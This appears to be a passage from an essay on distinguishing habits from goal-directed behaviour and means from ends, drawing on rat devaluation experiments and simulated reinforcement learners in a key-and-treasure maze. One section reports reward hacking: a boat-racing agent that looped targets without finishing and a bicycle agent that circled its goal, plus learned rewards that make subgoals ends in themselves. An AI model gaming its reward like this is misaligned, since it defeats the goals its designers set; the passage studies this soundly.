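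These results are less secure than they look in the table. A significant gap in one chamber and a non-significant gap in another don't establish that the two gaps differ, and no direct comparison in either experiment showed that the effect of spoiling the pellets depended on the chamber. In *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, Bouton (2021) nonetheless concludes that habits, unlike goal-directed actions, are specific to their context. A related series of experiments supports him: overtrained rats also pressed in a goal-directed way in a third chamber, after extinction in a second. But nearly all of this evidence comes from one laboratory. Habits fairly clearly weaken in a new place, but it is less clear how often goal-directed control takes over.

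### Surprises in the old chamber

A habit can be disrupted even when the rat stays in the same chamber. Bouton describes experiments in which his group trained rats until they pressed out of habit, then switched their pellets from grain to sucrose, or the reverse, for a single session. Making the original pellets unappealing afterwards reduced these rats' pressing but had no effect on rats whose pellets had not been switched. In another experiment, rats ate unfamiliar pellets, irrelevant to the task, in their home cage for half an hour just before the test, and this too made their pressing sensitive to the food's value. That result supports Watson and colleagues' suggestion that a meal before the test can disrupt a habit. Punishment seems to disrupt habits as well, since Balleine reports that rats pressing out of habit quickly adjust when a press delivers something unpleasant.

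Bouton proposes that a rat stops paying attention to what it is doing once the result is fully predictable, and that a surprise restores its attention. Experiments on how habits form fit this idea. His group trained rats to press a lever only while a tone was on. Pressing became habitual if every tone brought at least one pellet but stayed goal-directed if only half the tones did, even though the number of rewarded presses was matched. Bouton also allows that a surprise may simply act as a change of context. On either view, the rat still knows what the lever does after long practice, but the familiar situation suppresses that knowledge.

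Not every change of place has this effect, because what has happened to the animal in a place matters as well as whether it has practised the response there. In *Contexts Paired with Junk Food Impair Goal-Directed Behavior in Rats*, experimenters gave rats junk food in one chamber and ordinary chow in another, then trained them to press levers in a third. The rats' pressing was more habitual in the junk-food chamber, although they had not learnt to press there. Balleine describes similar effects of places that rats associate with cocaine or methamphetamine.

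Garrett (2023) offers a more radical alternative, in which a learner that only plans can appear to have habits tied to a context. The learner groups its experiences and assumes that each group follows different rules. After long training, it might treat the lever sessions as one situation and the illness as part of another. It would then press in the familiar chamber because it expected good pellets there, yet refuse the same pellets in a separate test. If rats work this way, their belief about the old chamber fades in a new one, and the laboratory habit may not be a habit at all.

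### What persistence in a new place is worth

Habit and goal-directed pursuit predict the same behavior in the old chamber, but in a new chamber habit should fade and pursuit should carry over. Persistence in a new chamber is therefore better evidence of pursuit. This gives the proposed mark some support from animal evidence, because an agent that keeps seeking something in unfamiliar situations is less likely to be responding to a familiar trigger.

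The support is limited because the extensively trained rats in Thrailkill and Bouton's experiment also pressed the lever in the neutral chamber. They pressed less than before, but they did so whether or not they still liked the food. If we counted any persistence in a new situation as a sign that an action is an end in itself, we would have to say that these rats had come to value pressing for its own sake. A weakened habit is a much simpler explanation. The chamber was new, but it contained the same sort of lever, which may well have helped trigger the pressing.

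A new situation is therefore a better test when it contains fewer of the old triggers, and better still if the old movement no longer works. An agent that walks to a key in an unfamiliar maze may just be responding to the sight of the key. That explanation is less plausible if the agent has to climb a ladder it has never used to reach the key. An experimenter should also measure how much the behaviour drops between the old place and the new one before concluding anything from its persistence.

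Even then, the pressing that carries over in the rats depends on the food. The moderately trained rats that pressed in the neutral chamber pressed less there if the food was spoiled, as one would expect if pressing was a means of getting it. To find out whether an agent wants something as an end, we need to break a different link.

### Breaking the link between key and treasure

In the rat experiments the broken link runs from an action to the food. The same procedure works one step further along, between the candidate end and the original end. For the agent in the maze, the relevant quantity is

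ΔP = P(treasure | key) − P(treasure | no key)

While the chests are locked, this might be 1 − 0 = 1. If the experimenter unlocks them all, it becomes 1 − 1 = 0. The treasure is just as valuable and the key is just as easy to get, but the key no longer helps the agent get the treasure. An agent that wanted keys only for the treasure should walk past them once it understands this, while an agent that wants keys for their own sake should still pick them up.

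Breaking the link between lever and food avoids a difficulty with devaluation, which can make an animal stop wanting an end as easily as a means. Similarly, unlocking the chests removes the need for a key without making the key itself less attractive.

The rat and human experiments can be misread in ways that also apply here, and the most serious is to overlook the agent's ignorance. An agent that always fetches a key before going to a chest will never learn that the key is unnecessary. Removing the chests soon teaches a learning agent that keys are useless, but when the chests are unlocked, treasure still follows the key every time, so the cached value of holding a key stays near 1 even if the agent never stops learning. Similarly, the student who responds in every window never finds out that waiting brings more reward. The experimenter has to make sure the agent learns that it can open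 chests without a key, perhaps by starting it beside a chest without one a few times.

If keys lie directly on the way to the chests, an agent that cares only about treasure has no particular reason to pick them up or to leave them, so picking them up also doesn't show that it values them. Molinero and colleagues make the same point about people, who can reasonably keep pressing when they lose nothing by it and it might still help. An equivalent of omission training, in which a chest gives less treasure to an agent carrying a key, would solve this. If an agent has experienced the difference and still goes out of its way to collect keys, it is giving up some treasure to get them, and the amount it will give up indicates how much it values them.

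Such an agent could still be collecting keys out of habit if it did so only in the old maze and by the old route. To rule out habit, the experimenter would have to break the link and block the old route in the same test.

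## Five simulated learners and a locked treasure

In an invented maze, we can block the old route and make the key useless at the same time, then test five learners whose workings we fully know. The example is an illustration, and we chose its numbers to keep the arithmetic short. We make the key useless by emptying the chest, which is simpler than unlocking it.

### The maze and the learners

At the start of each run, the agent can go left or right. Going right pays 2 and ends the run. Going left pays nothing and leads to a room with a key. On the next step, the agent opens a chest with treasure worth 10, which also ends the run. The discount factor is 0.9, so being in the key room is worth 10 and going left is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. All five learners have trained long enough that any values they store are accurate, and all five go left.

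- Learner A stores no values. It repeats whatever it has done most often in a given place, and at the start it has mostly gone left.
- Learner B stores a value for each action, 9 for left and 2 for right, and takes the action with the higher value.
- Learner C has a map of the maze and stores a value for each state. It looks ahead on the map as far as the key, stops there, and reads off the stored value of 10. After one step of discounting, left comes to 9.
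- Learner D has the same map but looks ahead all the way to the chest. It works out the 9 afresh from the treasure every time.
- Learner E also looks ahead all the way, but its own reward function, the rule by which it scores what happens to it, pays 10 for reaching the key on top of whatever the treasure pays. For E, left is worth 10 + 0.9 × 10 = 19.

D values the key only instrumentally, while E values it terminally. C is harder to classify because it uses a number that came from the treasure without considering the treasure itself.

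### A closed door, a new climb and an empty chest

The experimenter now empties the chest, closes the door on the left, and opens another way to the key, a climb that none of the learners has tried. C, D and E have maps, so the experimenter can tell them that the climb leads to the key and that the chest is empty. Going right still gives a reward of 2, and a run that ends at the closed door gives none.

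A goes left, as it always has, and runs into the door. B does the same, because it has a cached value of 9 for going left, 2 for going right and none for the climb. D calculates that the climb leads to the key and the key to an empty chest, for a total value of 0, so it goes right.

C looks ahead along the climb only as far as the key, where it finds a cached value of 10. It discounts this to 9 and climbs. It has marked the chest as empty on its map, but the chest is one step beyond the point where it stops looking ahead. E also climbs, because the key alone gives it a reward of 10.

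| Learner | Door closed, chest full | Door closed, chest empty | If the empty-chest test goes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Tries the door | Tries the door | Keeps trying the door |
| B | Tries the door | Tries the door | Goes right after three tries |
| C | Climbs | Climbs | Goes right after three climbs |
| D | Climbs | Goes right | Keeps going right |
| E | Climbs | Climbs | Keeps climbing |

Only C and E go after the key once both changes are made. If the chest were still full, D would climb too, and if the door were still open, A and B would go left and reach the key.

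The first choice after the change matters most. Suppose that B has given up on the door and then makes the climb by accident. It still has a value of 10 for opening the chest, so with a learning rate of 0.5 its value for climbing jumps from 0 to 4.5, well above the 2 it gets on the right. B will climb four more times before lower-than-expected rewards at the chest bring that value below 2. An observer who missed the accident would take B for a planner. Before counting a new route as evidence of pursuit, an experimenter has to know that the agent didn't find it by accident.

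### Two ways to get stuck at the door

A and B make the same mistake for different reasons, and researchers disagree about which is the better model of a habit. Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig (2019), in *Habits without Values*, favour something like A. In their model, taking an action strengthens the tendency to take it again, whatever the outcome. The model reproduces habits' insensitivity to devaluation and contingency degradation, and the effect of the reward schedule on how fast habits form. It also explains why people and animals often repeat their last choice for no good reason.

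If the test goes on, the two learners begin to behave differently. B's value for left halves with each failure, from 9 to 4.5, 2.25 and 1.125, so on the fourth run it goes right. Each time A pushes at the closed door, it repeats going left, which if anything strengthens its tendency to do so. A would outlast B at the door without wanting anything behind it, so we can't infer a learner's ends from its persistence at the old route.

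A pure repeater would have found the treasure only by luck, so the model pairs it with a second system that tracks value. *Re-aligning models of habitual and goal-directed decision-making* (Miller, Ludvig and colleagues) simulates such a pair choosing between two actions. One action yields a reward half the time and the other never does, until the two swap after 1,000 trials. The value-tracking system soon favours the newly rewarded action. The repeater favours the old one until long after the swap, when the agent has been choosing the new one consistently. Because the repeater learns by copying what the agent does, it can pick up the value-tracking system's choices.

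On this view, B isn't a model of habit. Its 9 is out of date, but it still reflects how much reward going left has brought. Miller and colleagues would group B with the planners in a single system that pursues valued outcomes. They point out that cached-value and model-based learning involve largely the same brain regions, mostly the ones that goal-directed behaviour depends on. *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab* raises a similar objection to treating cached values as habits. A dog that gets a treat whenever it obeys will obey more often because of what the treat is worth to it, whereas a habit is supposed not to depend on its outcome.

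*Hierarchical Action Control* defends a role for value, citing an experiment in which rats learnt two sequences of actions. Making an outcome worthless, or breaking its link with the action, reduced performance of the sequence that had earned that outcome but did not affect the individual responses. If well-practised sequences are habits, these habits were sensitive to value. A supporter of A could reply that a goal-directed system was choosing between the sequences and that only the steps within each were habitual. This reply is fairly plausible, since the paper itself calls the sequences "clearly goal-directed".

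The proposed mark survives either way, because neither A nor B has any reason to try the climb.

### A learner that notices an empty chest but not a new route

None of the five learners is a rigid routine that still depends on its payoff, like the person who knows only one way to the bakery. A method called the *successor representation* behaves like this. For each action, the agent stores how often it expects to visit each later state, counting later visits for less. It stores the reward in each state separately, and multiplies the two when it has to choose:

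value of an action = sum over states of (expected discounted visits × reward there)

For "left", the stored visits are 1 for the key room and 0.9 for the opened chest. The rewards there are 0 and 10, so left is worth 1 × 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. When the agent learns that the chest is empty, the 10 becomes 0 and the value of left drops to 0. The agent then goes right at once, without having to search the maze or first go left to the empty chest.

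The visits are harder to correct because they summarise the agent's past runs. If the chest is full and the door is closed, this agent still has a cached value of 9 for going left and no value for climbing, so it tries the door.

In *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* (2017), Russek, Momennejad and colleagues simulated both kinds of change in grid mazes modelled on Edward Tolman's experiments with rats. In one simulation, the agent first wandered at random. The researchers then repeatedly placed it on a square with a reward, so that it learnt about the reward without walking there. When they returned it to the start, it immediately took the shortest path to the reward.

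In the other simulation, the agent learnt a path to a reward and the researchers then put a barrier across it. They placed the agent next to the barrier until it had learnt that the path was blocked. When they returned it to the start, it still headed for the barrier. It had updated the expected visits for the square next to the barrier, but not for the squares leading up to it. Russek and colleagues found no parameter settings that let the agent pass this test, whereas a full planner took the detour.

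People show a milder version of the same pattern. In *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning*, Momennejad, Russek and colleagues (2017) ran two experiments in which participants adjusted better to changed rewards than to changed transitions between states. The researchers took this as evidence that people store predictions of future states, though other mechanisms could produce a similar difference. *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* simulates one alternative, an ordinary planner with a learning rate of 0.9 for rewards and 0.3 for transitions. Such a planner would presumably also adjust more slowly when transitions change.

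An agent can fail the novel-means test without acting out of habit in the sense used here. The successor representation agent ignores a good route to the key, but it stops going left once the treasure is worthless.

### How far ahead the planner looks

C's method is common. Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, note that searching through every possible future takes a lot of computation, so reinforcement learning programs often search partway and use cached values for the rest. They suggest that an animal working for a stimulus that used to come with food may do the same, planning as far as the stimulus and relying on a stored value from there. People, too, may choose a goal by its stored value and then plan how to reach it.

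Their own model keeps planning and caching separate, so it is more like a B and a D competing to control one animal. Each system estimates an action's value and how uncertain that estimate is, and the more certain system controls the choice. Early in training, the planner is more certain because a new experience immediately affects every value it computes, while caching passes new information back only one step at a time. But in the model, each step of search adds some error, while reading a cached value does not.

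In Daw and colleagues' simulations, the cache took control of lever pressing after long practice with a single lever. The planner kept control of the next action, going to the food tray, because it had one fewer step to search. When the simulated animal had two actions for two foods, the planner kept control of both, because experience was spread more thinly and the planner makes better use of scarce data. This explanation of why rats with two actions stay sensitive to the food's value differs from Dickinson's.

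Daw and colleagues also use the model to reinterpret incentive learning. They propose that the planner already has a roughly correct estimate of what a food is worth in a new bodily state, and that tasting the food makes this estimate certain enough for the planner to take over from the cache. On the usual account, the planner gets the new value only from tasting. If Daw and colleagues are right, rats with a disabled caching system should adjust without tasting the food.

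An animal of this kind can act like B in one situation and like D in another. C and D are even more alike, since they differ only in where the search stops. Suppose that the climb takes three steps instead of one, and that the chest is empty as before. A planner that looks one step ahead reaches a rung of the ladder with no stored value, and goes right. If it looks three steps ahead, it reaches the key, computes 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29 and climbs. If it looks four steps ahead, it reaches the empty chest and goes right.

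So a learner appears to want the key for itself only if its search reaches the key but not the chest. One of the learners that Russek and colleagues simulated, a one-step planner with cached state values much like C, failed both of their tests. It could not plan a route to the new reward or around the barrier, because it looked only one step ahead.

A person can be in C's position. Someone might walk to an unfamiliar branch of a café to collect another loyalty stamp, even though they know the whole chain is closing next week. They took a new route to the stamp, but they would probably stop pursuing it as soon as they asked themselves what it was for. Giving an agent more time to think is therefore a useful test on its own, when the experimenter can do it. With more time, C would turn into D and go right, while E, which has already looked at the chest, would still climb.

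### Three visits to an empty chest

The other way to correct C is to let it climb, open the chest and get nothing. With a learning rate of 0.5, the update rule halves the stored value of the key each time this happens.

| Run | Stored value of the key | Value of climbing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 9 | Climb |
| 2 | 5 | 4.5 | Climb |
| 3 | 2.5 | 2.25 | Climb |
| 4 | 1.25 | 1.125 | Go right for 2 |

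C quits after its third visit. E has the same experiences but never quits, because its own reward function gives it 10 for each climb and 2 for going right.

Both learners climbed because of a 10 attached to the key. C's 10 is an estimate of the reward to come, so an empty chest is evidence that it is wrong. E's 10 is not an estimate of anything, so no fact about the chest could count against it. For simple learners like these, this seems to be the clearest meaning we can give to valuing something for its own sake. C is therefore seeking treasure with out-of-date information.

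But if C can no longer learn, it keeps its old 10 and behaves exactly like E in this test. An observer would have to look inside the agents or change something else in the maze to tell them apart.

When C is learning, how long it persists depends on its learning rate. At a rate of 0.1, C makes 15 useless visits before it goes right, and at 0.01 it makes 150. Watching an agent fetch 100 useless keys would therefore rule out the faster learners but not the slowest one. The experimenter needs to know roughly how fast the agent learns from disappointment in general. One could measure how long the agent takes to give up something it clearly wants only as a means, and then see whether it holds on to keys for much longer.

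### Counting the treasure twice

A further change to the maze separates C from E even when neither can learn. The chest is full again, the door on the left is open again, and a new path leads from the key room back to the start. The agent can now reach the key on every second step indefinitely, as long as it never opens the chest, because doing so still ends the run.

If E goes back and forth, it collects 10 now, 10 again after two steps, and so on:

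10 + 0.81 × 10 + 0.81² × 10 + … = 10 / (1 − 0.81) ≈ 52.6

Taking the key and then the treasure is worth only 19 to E, so it keeps circling and leaves the treasure. C, standing in the key room, compares 10 for opening the chest with 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 for going back to the start, and opens the chest. C's 10 for the key represents the value of the treasure, while E counts its 10 in addition to the treasure. If E's 10 began as a forecast of treasure and somehow became a reward, then E is counting the same treasure twice, and it can collect the extra 10 again on every visit.

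The test works only if the chest is full. If it is empty and C can't learn, C will circle too, since going back still looks worth 8.1 and the chest is worth nothing. E must also be able to collect its reward repeatedly. An agent that only wanted to have held a key once would take the key and then open the chest.

Marklund and colleagues prove a related result for their three-state example, where they measure average reward per step instead of discounting. They say that a substitute reward function *conflates* reward and value when, apart from its scale and a constant, it equals

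(1 − β)r + βV

where r is the true reward in a state, V is the state's value under the best policy, and β is the degree of conflation, above 0 and at most 1. Take any fixed β, however small. If the reward at the terminal goal is large enough and the wait after it long enough, the policy that does best by the substitute earns the worst possible true reward.

The maze helps explain why a slight error can do so much damage. If the key gives a reward of k instead of 10, circling is worth k/0.19, and taking the key and then the treasure is worth k + 9, so circling wins when k is more than about 2.1. With a discount factor of 0.99, that threshold falls to about 0.2. The less the agent discounts the future, the smaller the mistaken reward needed to keep it from the treasure.

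According to Marklund and colleagues, an environment is vulnerable when its high-reward states are hard to revisit and some state with high value but little reward is easy to revisit. Here, opening the chest ends the run, while the agent can return to the key at any time. The researchers list real cases of agents that circled in a similar way. In a boat-racing game, an agent rewarded for hitting targets along the course kept hitting the same targets without finishing a lap. Another agent, learning to ride a simulated bicycle, got rewards for moving closer to its goal and rode around it. However, the theorem covers only the three-state example, and the researchers expect that real reward functions will rarely fit their definition exactly.

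An agent like E can arise when an AI system learns its reward function from people's choices. In the usual method, a person compares two short stretches of behaviour, and the system assumes that people tend to prefer the one that contains more reward. *Reward Learning*, a set of lecture notes (Van Roy, 2025), gives the example of a robot on a grid with a treasure in one corner. If neither stretch reaches the treasure, the method predicts that the person will have no preference. Real people are likely to prefer the stretch in which the robot moves towards the treasure, and the method can explain this preference only by treating the squares near the treasure as rewarding in themselves.

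Marklund and colleagues show that if people choose partly by what they expect to happen next, and a system learns from enough comparisons between single moves, the reward function it learns is the value function plus a constant. Someone who, like D, wants keys only for the treasure could therefore train a system that wants keys for their own sake. Van Roy describes a remedy that scores each stretch by the reward it contains plus the value of the state in which it ends, and learns both quantities from the choices.

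A designer can reward an agent for a useful step without making that step an end in itself. Marklund and colleagues cite a method by Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) for adding such rewards without changing which policies are best. The designer assigns a number Φ to each state and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Suppose Φ is 10 in the key room and 0 everywhere else, and γ is 0.9. Entering the key room then adds 0.9 × 10 = 9 to the reward, and going back to the start subtracts 10. The subtraction comes one step later, so it is discounted to 9, and the round trip adds nothing in total.

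Opening the full chest gives a reward of 10 and a penalty of 10, so the whole route is still worth 9, as it was without the bonus. If the chest is empty, opening it brings only the penalty, and the route is worth 0. A planner with this reward function that looks ahead as far as the chest would go right, even though it is rewarded for every key it reaches.

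## Rats that learn a new response for a light after its food is spoiled

Parkinson, Roberts and colleagues (2005), in *Acquisition of instrumental conditioned reinforcement is resistant to the devaluation*, put rats in much the same position as the simulated learners facing a closed door and an empty chest. The candidate end was a visual cue, here called the light, and the original end was the sugar water that used to follow it. The experimenters spoiled the sugar water and gave the rats a new way to turn on the light.

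Rigoli (2025), in *On the origin of the reward function*, describes an experiment in which experimenters showed rats a light before each delivery of sugar water, until the rats reacted to the light itself. The experimenters then paired the sugar water with illness. Afterwards, they gave the rats a lever that turned on the light and delivered nothing else. The rats learnt to press it and did so repeatedly.

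Pressing was a new response that had never brought these rats any sugar water, so habit can't explain this result in the way it can explain why some rats keep pressing a familiar lever for spoiled food.

The experiment adapts the usual test for a conditioned reinforcer. In that test, as defined in *The amygdala* (Fernando, Murray and Milton, 2013), an animal first learns that a cue comes with food and then gets two levers, one that produces the cue and one that does nothing. If the animal learns to press the lever that produces the cue, the cue can strengthen a new action even though food no longer comes. But the animal may be pressing because it expects food to follow the cue. Spoiling the food should remove that reason.

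### Repeating the experiment with a control cue

Burke, Franz and colleagues (2007), in *Conditioned reinforcement can be mediated by either outcome-specific or general affective representations*, obtained the same result with eleven rats. Over two to three weeks, the rats learnt that a 30-second cue came with three flavoured sugar pellets. For most of them, a second cue came with nothing. One group then ate the pellets for ten minutes and was injected with lithium chloride immediately afterwards. The other group had the same injections but ate the pellets on different days. After two or three rounds, the first group refused the pellets.

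For the test, Burke and colleagues removed the food cup and gave the rats a lever and a chain. About every second response on one produced the food cue for one second, and about every second response on the other produced the control cue. Over three half-hour sessions, the rats responded more for the food cue (p = 0.043). Spoiling the pellets beforehand made no significant difference (p > 0.62).

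The control cue matters because a rat in a bare box may like making anything happen, even just a sudden light or noise. A rat that responded for that reason should have worked just as hard for the control cue. The lever produced the food cue for some rats and the chain produced it for others, so a general preference for the lever can't explain the result either.

However, the preference for the food cue is only narrowly significant at the usual 0.05 threshold, and a study with eleven rats in two groups could easily miss a moderate effect of spoiling the food. We can safely conclude only that the cue kept at least some of its value. A second experiment by Burke and colleagues strengthens the evidence. Twelve rats that had undergone sham surgery also preferred the food cue, and the experimenters again detected no effect of spoiling the pellets.

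### A particular food or a good feeling

Burke and colleagues wanted to know why rats work for a cue. The cue might bring a particular food to mind, or it might arouse a good feeling that any tasty food would, which they call *general affect*. To separate these possibilities, they used a procedure called *transreinforcer blocking*, which works because an animal learns little about a new cue when an older one already predicts everything that happens.

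Suppose light A comes before banana pellets and light B before grape pellets, and the rats like both equally. The experimenters then add sound X to light A and sound Y to light B, and give banana pellets after both pairs. The rats learn almost nothing about X because light A already predicts banana pellets. Light B predicts pellets that are just as good but grape-flavoured, so Y can become a signal for banana in particular without acquiring general value.

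The five rats given this training worked about as hard for Y as for A, and harder for either than for X. So a cue that mainly brings a particular food to mind can also strengthen a new action. In a related study that Burke and colleagues summarise, spoiling the food eliminated intact rats' responding for a cue like Y. Burke and colleagues conclude that the general feeling is the part of an ordinary cue's value that survives.

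The result for Y also suggests that the change of place does not fully explain the main result. Burke and colleagues made the rats ill after meals in their home cages, then tested them in a separate chamber. Garrett's learner treats the two places as different situations, so it would fail to apply in the chamber what it learnt in the cage. If the rats had only made the same mistake, spoiling the food should not have stopped rats working for Y.

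Spoiling the food should have removed one of the rats' two reasons to want an ordinary cue, so it is a little puzzling that they didn't respond less for it. Perhaps either reason is enough by itself. The rats worked about equally hard for A and Y, which fits that idea, but the groups were too small to settle it.

In the related study, rats with damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead, worked normally for an ordinary cue but not for one like Y. Rigoli infers that this region contributes when a rat seeks a cue as a means to food, but not when it seeks the cue as an end.

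### Reacting to a light and working for it

A rat that has learnt that a light means food will typically check the food cup when the light comes on. This reaction depends on the food's current value. Pickens, Saddoris and colleagues (2005), in *Orbitofrontal lesions impair use of cue-outcome associations in a devaluation task*, found that intact rats reacted less to a light after the food it predicted had become associated with illness. So rats can connect a light with its food's new value, even when they learn that the food is bad while the light is absent.

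*Nucleus accumbens core and shell are necessary for reinforcer devaluation effects* reports the same drop in intact rats. Rats with damage to the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in motivation, kept reacting to the cue as if the food were still good. But both groups worked about equally hard to produce the cue.

Burke and colleagues found a different pattern after damage to the amygdala, a region important for emotional learning. Twelve rats with this damage reacted normally to the food cue during training but showed no preference for it when they could work to produce it. (In some of them the damage extended beyond the part of the amygdala that the experimenters had aimed at, so the result doesn't show exactly which part is necessary.)

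Spoiling the food can reduce rats' reactions to a cue but leave how hard they work for it largely intact, so the two seem to depend on partly different processes. Similarly, someone who got food poisoning at a restaurant might still enjoy its jingle but no longer go there when they hear it.

### A tone that keeps its effect after the light has lost it

If the light has acquired value, it might pass some of that value on to another cue. Experimenters test this with *second-order conditioning*, in which they pair a new cue with one that already predicts food. Rigoli describes an experiment by Rescorla in which animals first learnt that a light came before food and then that a tone came before the light. The animals got no food in the second stage, but they began reacting to the tone too. When Rescorla then devalued the food, the animals stopped reacting to the light but continued reacting to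 the tone.

The tone could gain value without food because the update rule passes some of the light's stored value back to it, as it did with the key's value. The tone's value then contains no information about the food, so spoiling the food doesn't change it.

Rigoli suggests that cues further removed from food depend less on what the food is worth. The order of learning seems to matter too. *Responding to preconditioned cues is devaluation sensitive and requires orbitofrontal cortex* reports an experiment in which rats were first shown pairs of neutral cues, then learnt that the second cue of one pair was followed by reward. They then also reacted to the first cue of that pair, although it had never come directly before reward. This reaction weakened when the reward was devalued.

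Here too, the first cue was one step removed from the reward, but the second cue had no value to pass back to it when the rats experienced the two together. To expect reward after the first cue, the rats had to combine two facts, that the first cue leads to the second and that the second leads to reward. A cue's dependence on the food therefore seems to reflect how the cue gained its effect, and not only how many steps separate it from the food.

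In experiments with fear, rats learnt that one cue predicted a shock and that a second cue predicted the first. The experimenters then presented the first cue repeatedly without a shock until the rats stopped reacting to it, but the rats still reacted to the second cue. That reaction had apparently become independent of both the shock and the cue through which the rats had learnt it.

Rigoli concludes that Rescorla's animals saw the light partly as a means to food and partly as an incentive in itself, and the tone only as an incentive in itself. The conclusion about the tone seems too quick. A reaction that a familiar stimulus triggers regardless of the food's current value fits the definition of a habit, and an animal can react to a tone without wanting to hear it. To show that it wants the tone, experimenters would have to spoil the food and then see whether the animal learns a new response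 that produces only the tone. Rigoli acknowledges that nobody has yet done this.

### Rigoli's case for acquired ends

The new response for the light is better evidence, and Rigoli's argument relies mainly on it. He describes a decision as a tree of possible actions and their consequences. An outcome is an end if the agent's reward function gives it a positive value, though an outcome with a value of zero can still be useful as a means.

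Many theories of decision-making assume that evolution sets the reward function, giving food a positive number and pain a negative one. Rigoli argues that experience can add to it in two steps. First, pairing the light with food gives the light a cached value. Later, when the rat makes a choice, that cached value enters its reward function, and the rat treats the light as good in itself. The rats in Parkinson and colleagues' experiment no longer wanted sugar water, so they can't have been pressing the lever to get it. On Rigoli's account, they pressed it because they wanted the light.

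One objection is that a cached value is a forecast of reward and so, by definition, can't be part of the reward function. Rigoli thinks this is too strict, because anyone who accepts that a reward function can be learnt should be open to cached values entering it. This is a fair defence of the possibility, but it doesn't show that cached values do enter the reward function.

The light's cached value is enough to explain the rats' behaviour. When a rat first presses the lever, perhaps by accident, the light comes on. Because the light has a high cached value, the update rule raises the value of pressing, and the rat presses more. Learner B learned the same way after finding the climb by chance, although it had no map and its reward function didn't reward keys.

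This also limits what the new lever shows about the proposed mark. Pressing the lever had never brought the rats sugar water, but it did produce the light, and they learnt by trial and error that it was worth pressing. A planner told about the climb would choose to climb before ever trying it. The experiment is strong evidence that value had become attached to the light and could support more than one action, but much weaker evidence that the rats planned how to get the light.

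Rigoli's explanation of why such a mechanism might have evolved raises a similar difficulty. Like Daw and colleagues, he points to the effort of searching far ahead. An animal could save that effort by pursuing things that usually lead to food without tracing the steps from each one to the food.

But learner C gets the same saving by stopping its search at the key. It does this without acquiring a new end, and it can drop the key when its forecast turns out to be wrong. So the evolutionary argument gives good reason to expect animals to store values on cues, but little reason to expect those values to become permanent rewards.

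Rigoli also thinks people can acquire ends by imitation. Rigoli and Lennon (2025), in *Cultural Incentive Learning*, describe an experiment in which children aged three to five received a plastic disc for each correct response in a task. At first, the discs did not improve their performance. The children then watched other children receive discs but could not see how they earned them. Afterwards, the discs improved the first children's performance on another task. Rigoli and Lennon think these children inferred that the others wanted the discs and came to want them too. But a child who sees others collecting discs might reasonably suppose that discs are good for something, and so want them as a means.

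### A forecast, a feeling or an attraction

The strongest alternative to Rigoli's account is that the light's value is an out-of-date forecast. The experimenters spoiled the food without showing the rats the light, so nothing corrected the light's value before the test. Once the rats could turn the light on, they repeatedly saw it without food, and each time should have lowered its value a little. If this alternative is right, the rats were in the same position as learner C on its first few climbs.

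This fits the evidence from devaluation at least as well as Rigoli's account. It also explains why the light keeps its value while a cue like Y loses it. Spoiling the food changes a value the rat works out from the food, but not one it has stored for the cue.

Burke and colleagues' explanation in terms of general affect is compatible with the same account, because a good feeling that the light arouses without bringing any particular food to mind is much like a cached value. Their explanation covers what kind of value survives the spoiling of the food, but it doesn't settle whether the rat would stop valuing the light after enough experience of it without food.

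If the rat presses to get the feeling the light arouses, the feeling is the end and the light is a means to it. We might test this by offering another cue that arouses the same feeling and seeing whether the rat accepts it just as readily. Even if it did, the result wouldn't be conclusive, because ends can be interchangeable too. A person who listens to music for its own sake may not care which of two favourite records is playing.

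Attraction to the cue could also explain the result. Animals often approach a cue that has come with food, and Fernando and colleagues mention that a rat may lick a cue that signals a liquid. If the lever is close to the light, a rat drawn to the light might press it by accident. This probably isn't what happened in Burke and colleagues' experiment, because they varied where the lever and chain were placed, as well as which cue each produced. The cue also appeared only after a response, so it couldn't have drawn the rat to make the first one.

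A broader kind of attraction is harder to rule out. The light may excite the rat each time it appears and make it repeat whatever it has just done, so that the rat learns the new response without ever aiming at the light. Experimenters could check this with the standard devaluation test, using the light in place of the food. They would make the light unpleasant while the lever is absent, then return the lever with the light disconnected. A rat that had been pressing to see the light should press less from the start.

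### What a lasting end would have to show

A rat that learns a new response to get the light after its food is spoiled fits the same cell of the earlier table whether it values the light as an end in itself or has a stale value for it. To tell the two apart, we need to know what happens as the rat keeps seeing the light without food.

According to Rigoli, a cue gradually stops motivating choice when an animal repeatedly experiences it without food or another innate reward. We would expect this if the cue's value were a forecast that experience corrects. By contrast, a hungry rat will keep working for food even though no other reward follows it.

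It is less clear how quickly the light's effect fades. In Burke and colleagues' second experiment, the undamaged rats' preference for the food cue grew over three daily half-hour sessions, even though no food came. This may be because the rats were still learning which response produced the cue. They may also have been slow to notice that food no longer followed it, since they had learnt about the cue in 30-second presentations and now saw it for one second at a time. The three sessions show that the light's effect doesn't vanish immediately, but they are too few to show that it lasts.

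The light may keep some of its value even after a rat stops pressing. Fernando and colleagues describe extinction as new learning that suppresses the old learning in a particular place without erasing it. A reaction to a cue can return in a different chamber or after some time. Rigoli suggests that acquired ends may also survive in this way, though he notes that nobody has systematically studied extinction in conditioned reinforcement. If the rat resumed pressing in another chamber, that would not prove him right, because a rat that had learnt only that the light brings no food in the first chamber might reasonably try again elsewhere.

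Rigoli also points out that people acquire many of their ethical values when young and largely keep them as adults. This might be evidence that acquired ends can last, but the comparison with a light that no longer brings food is loose. Someone who learnt to value generosity because their parents praised it will probably still get thanks and approval for it, so their experience is closer to that of a rat whose light still brings food now and then.

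To show that the light had become a lasting end, experimenters would have to keep presenting it without food until the rats had had time to correct a forecast of food. They could estimate how long that takes by training the same rats with a cue like Y, which rats seem to seek only for its food, and measuring how quickly the rats give it up once the food stops. If the rats gave up Y after a few sessions but kept working for the light for months, slow learning would be a poor but possible explanation, since the value stored on the light might change more slowly. It would also help to vary how many times the light is first paired with food. Long training can make lever pressing insensitive to the food's value, and Rigoli notes that nobody has checked whether it does the same for a conditioned reinforcer.

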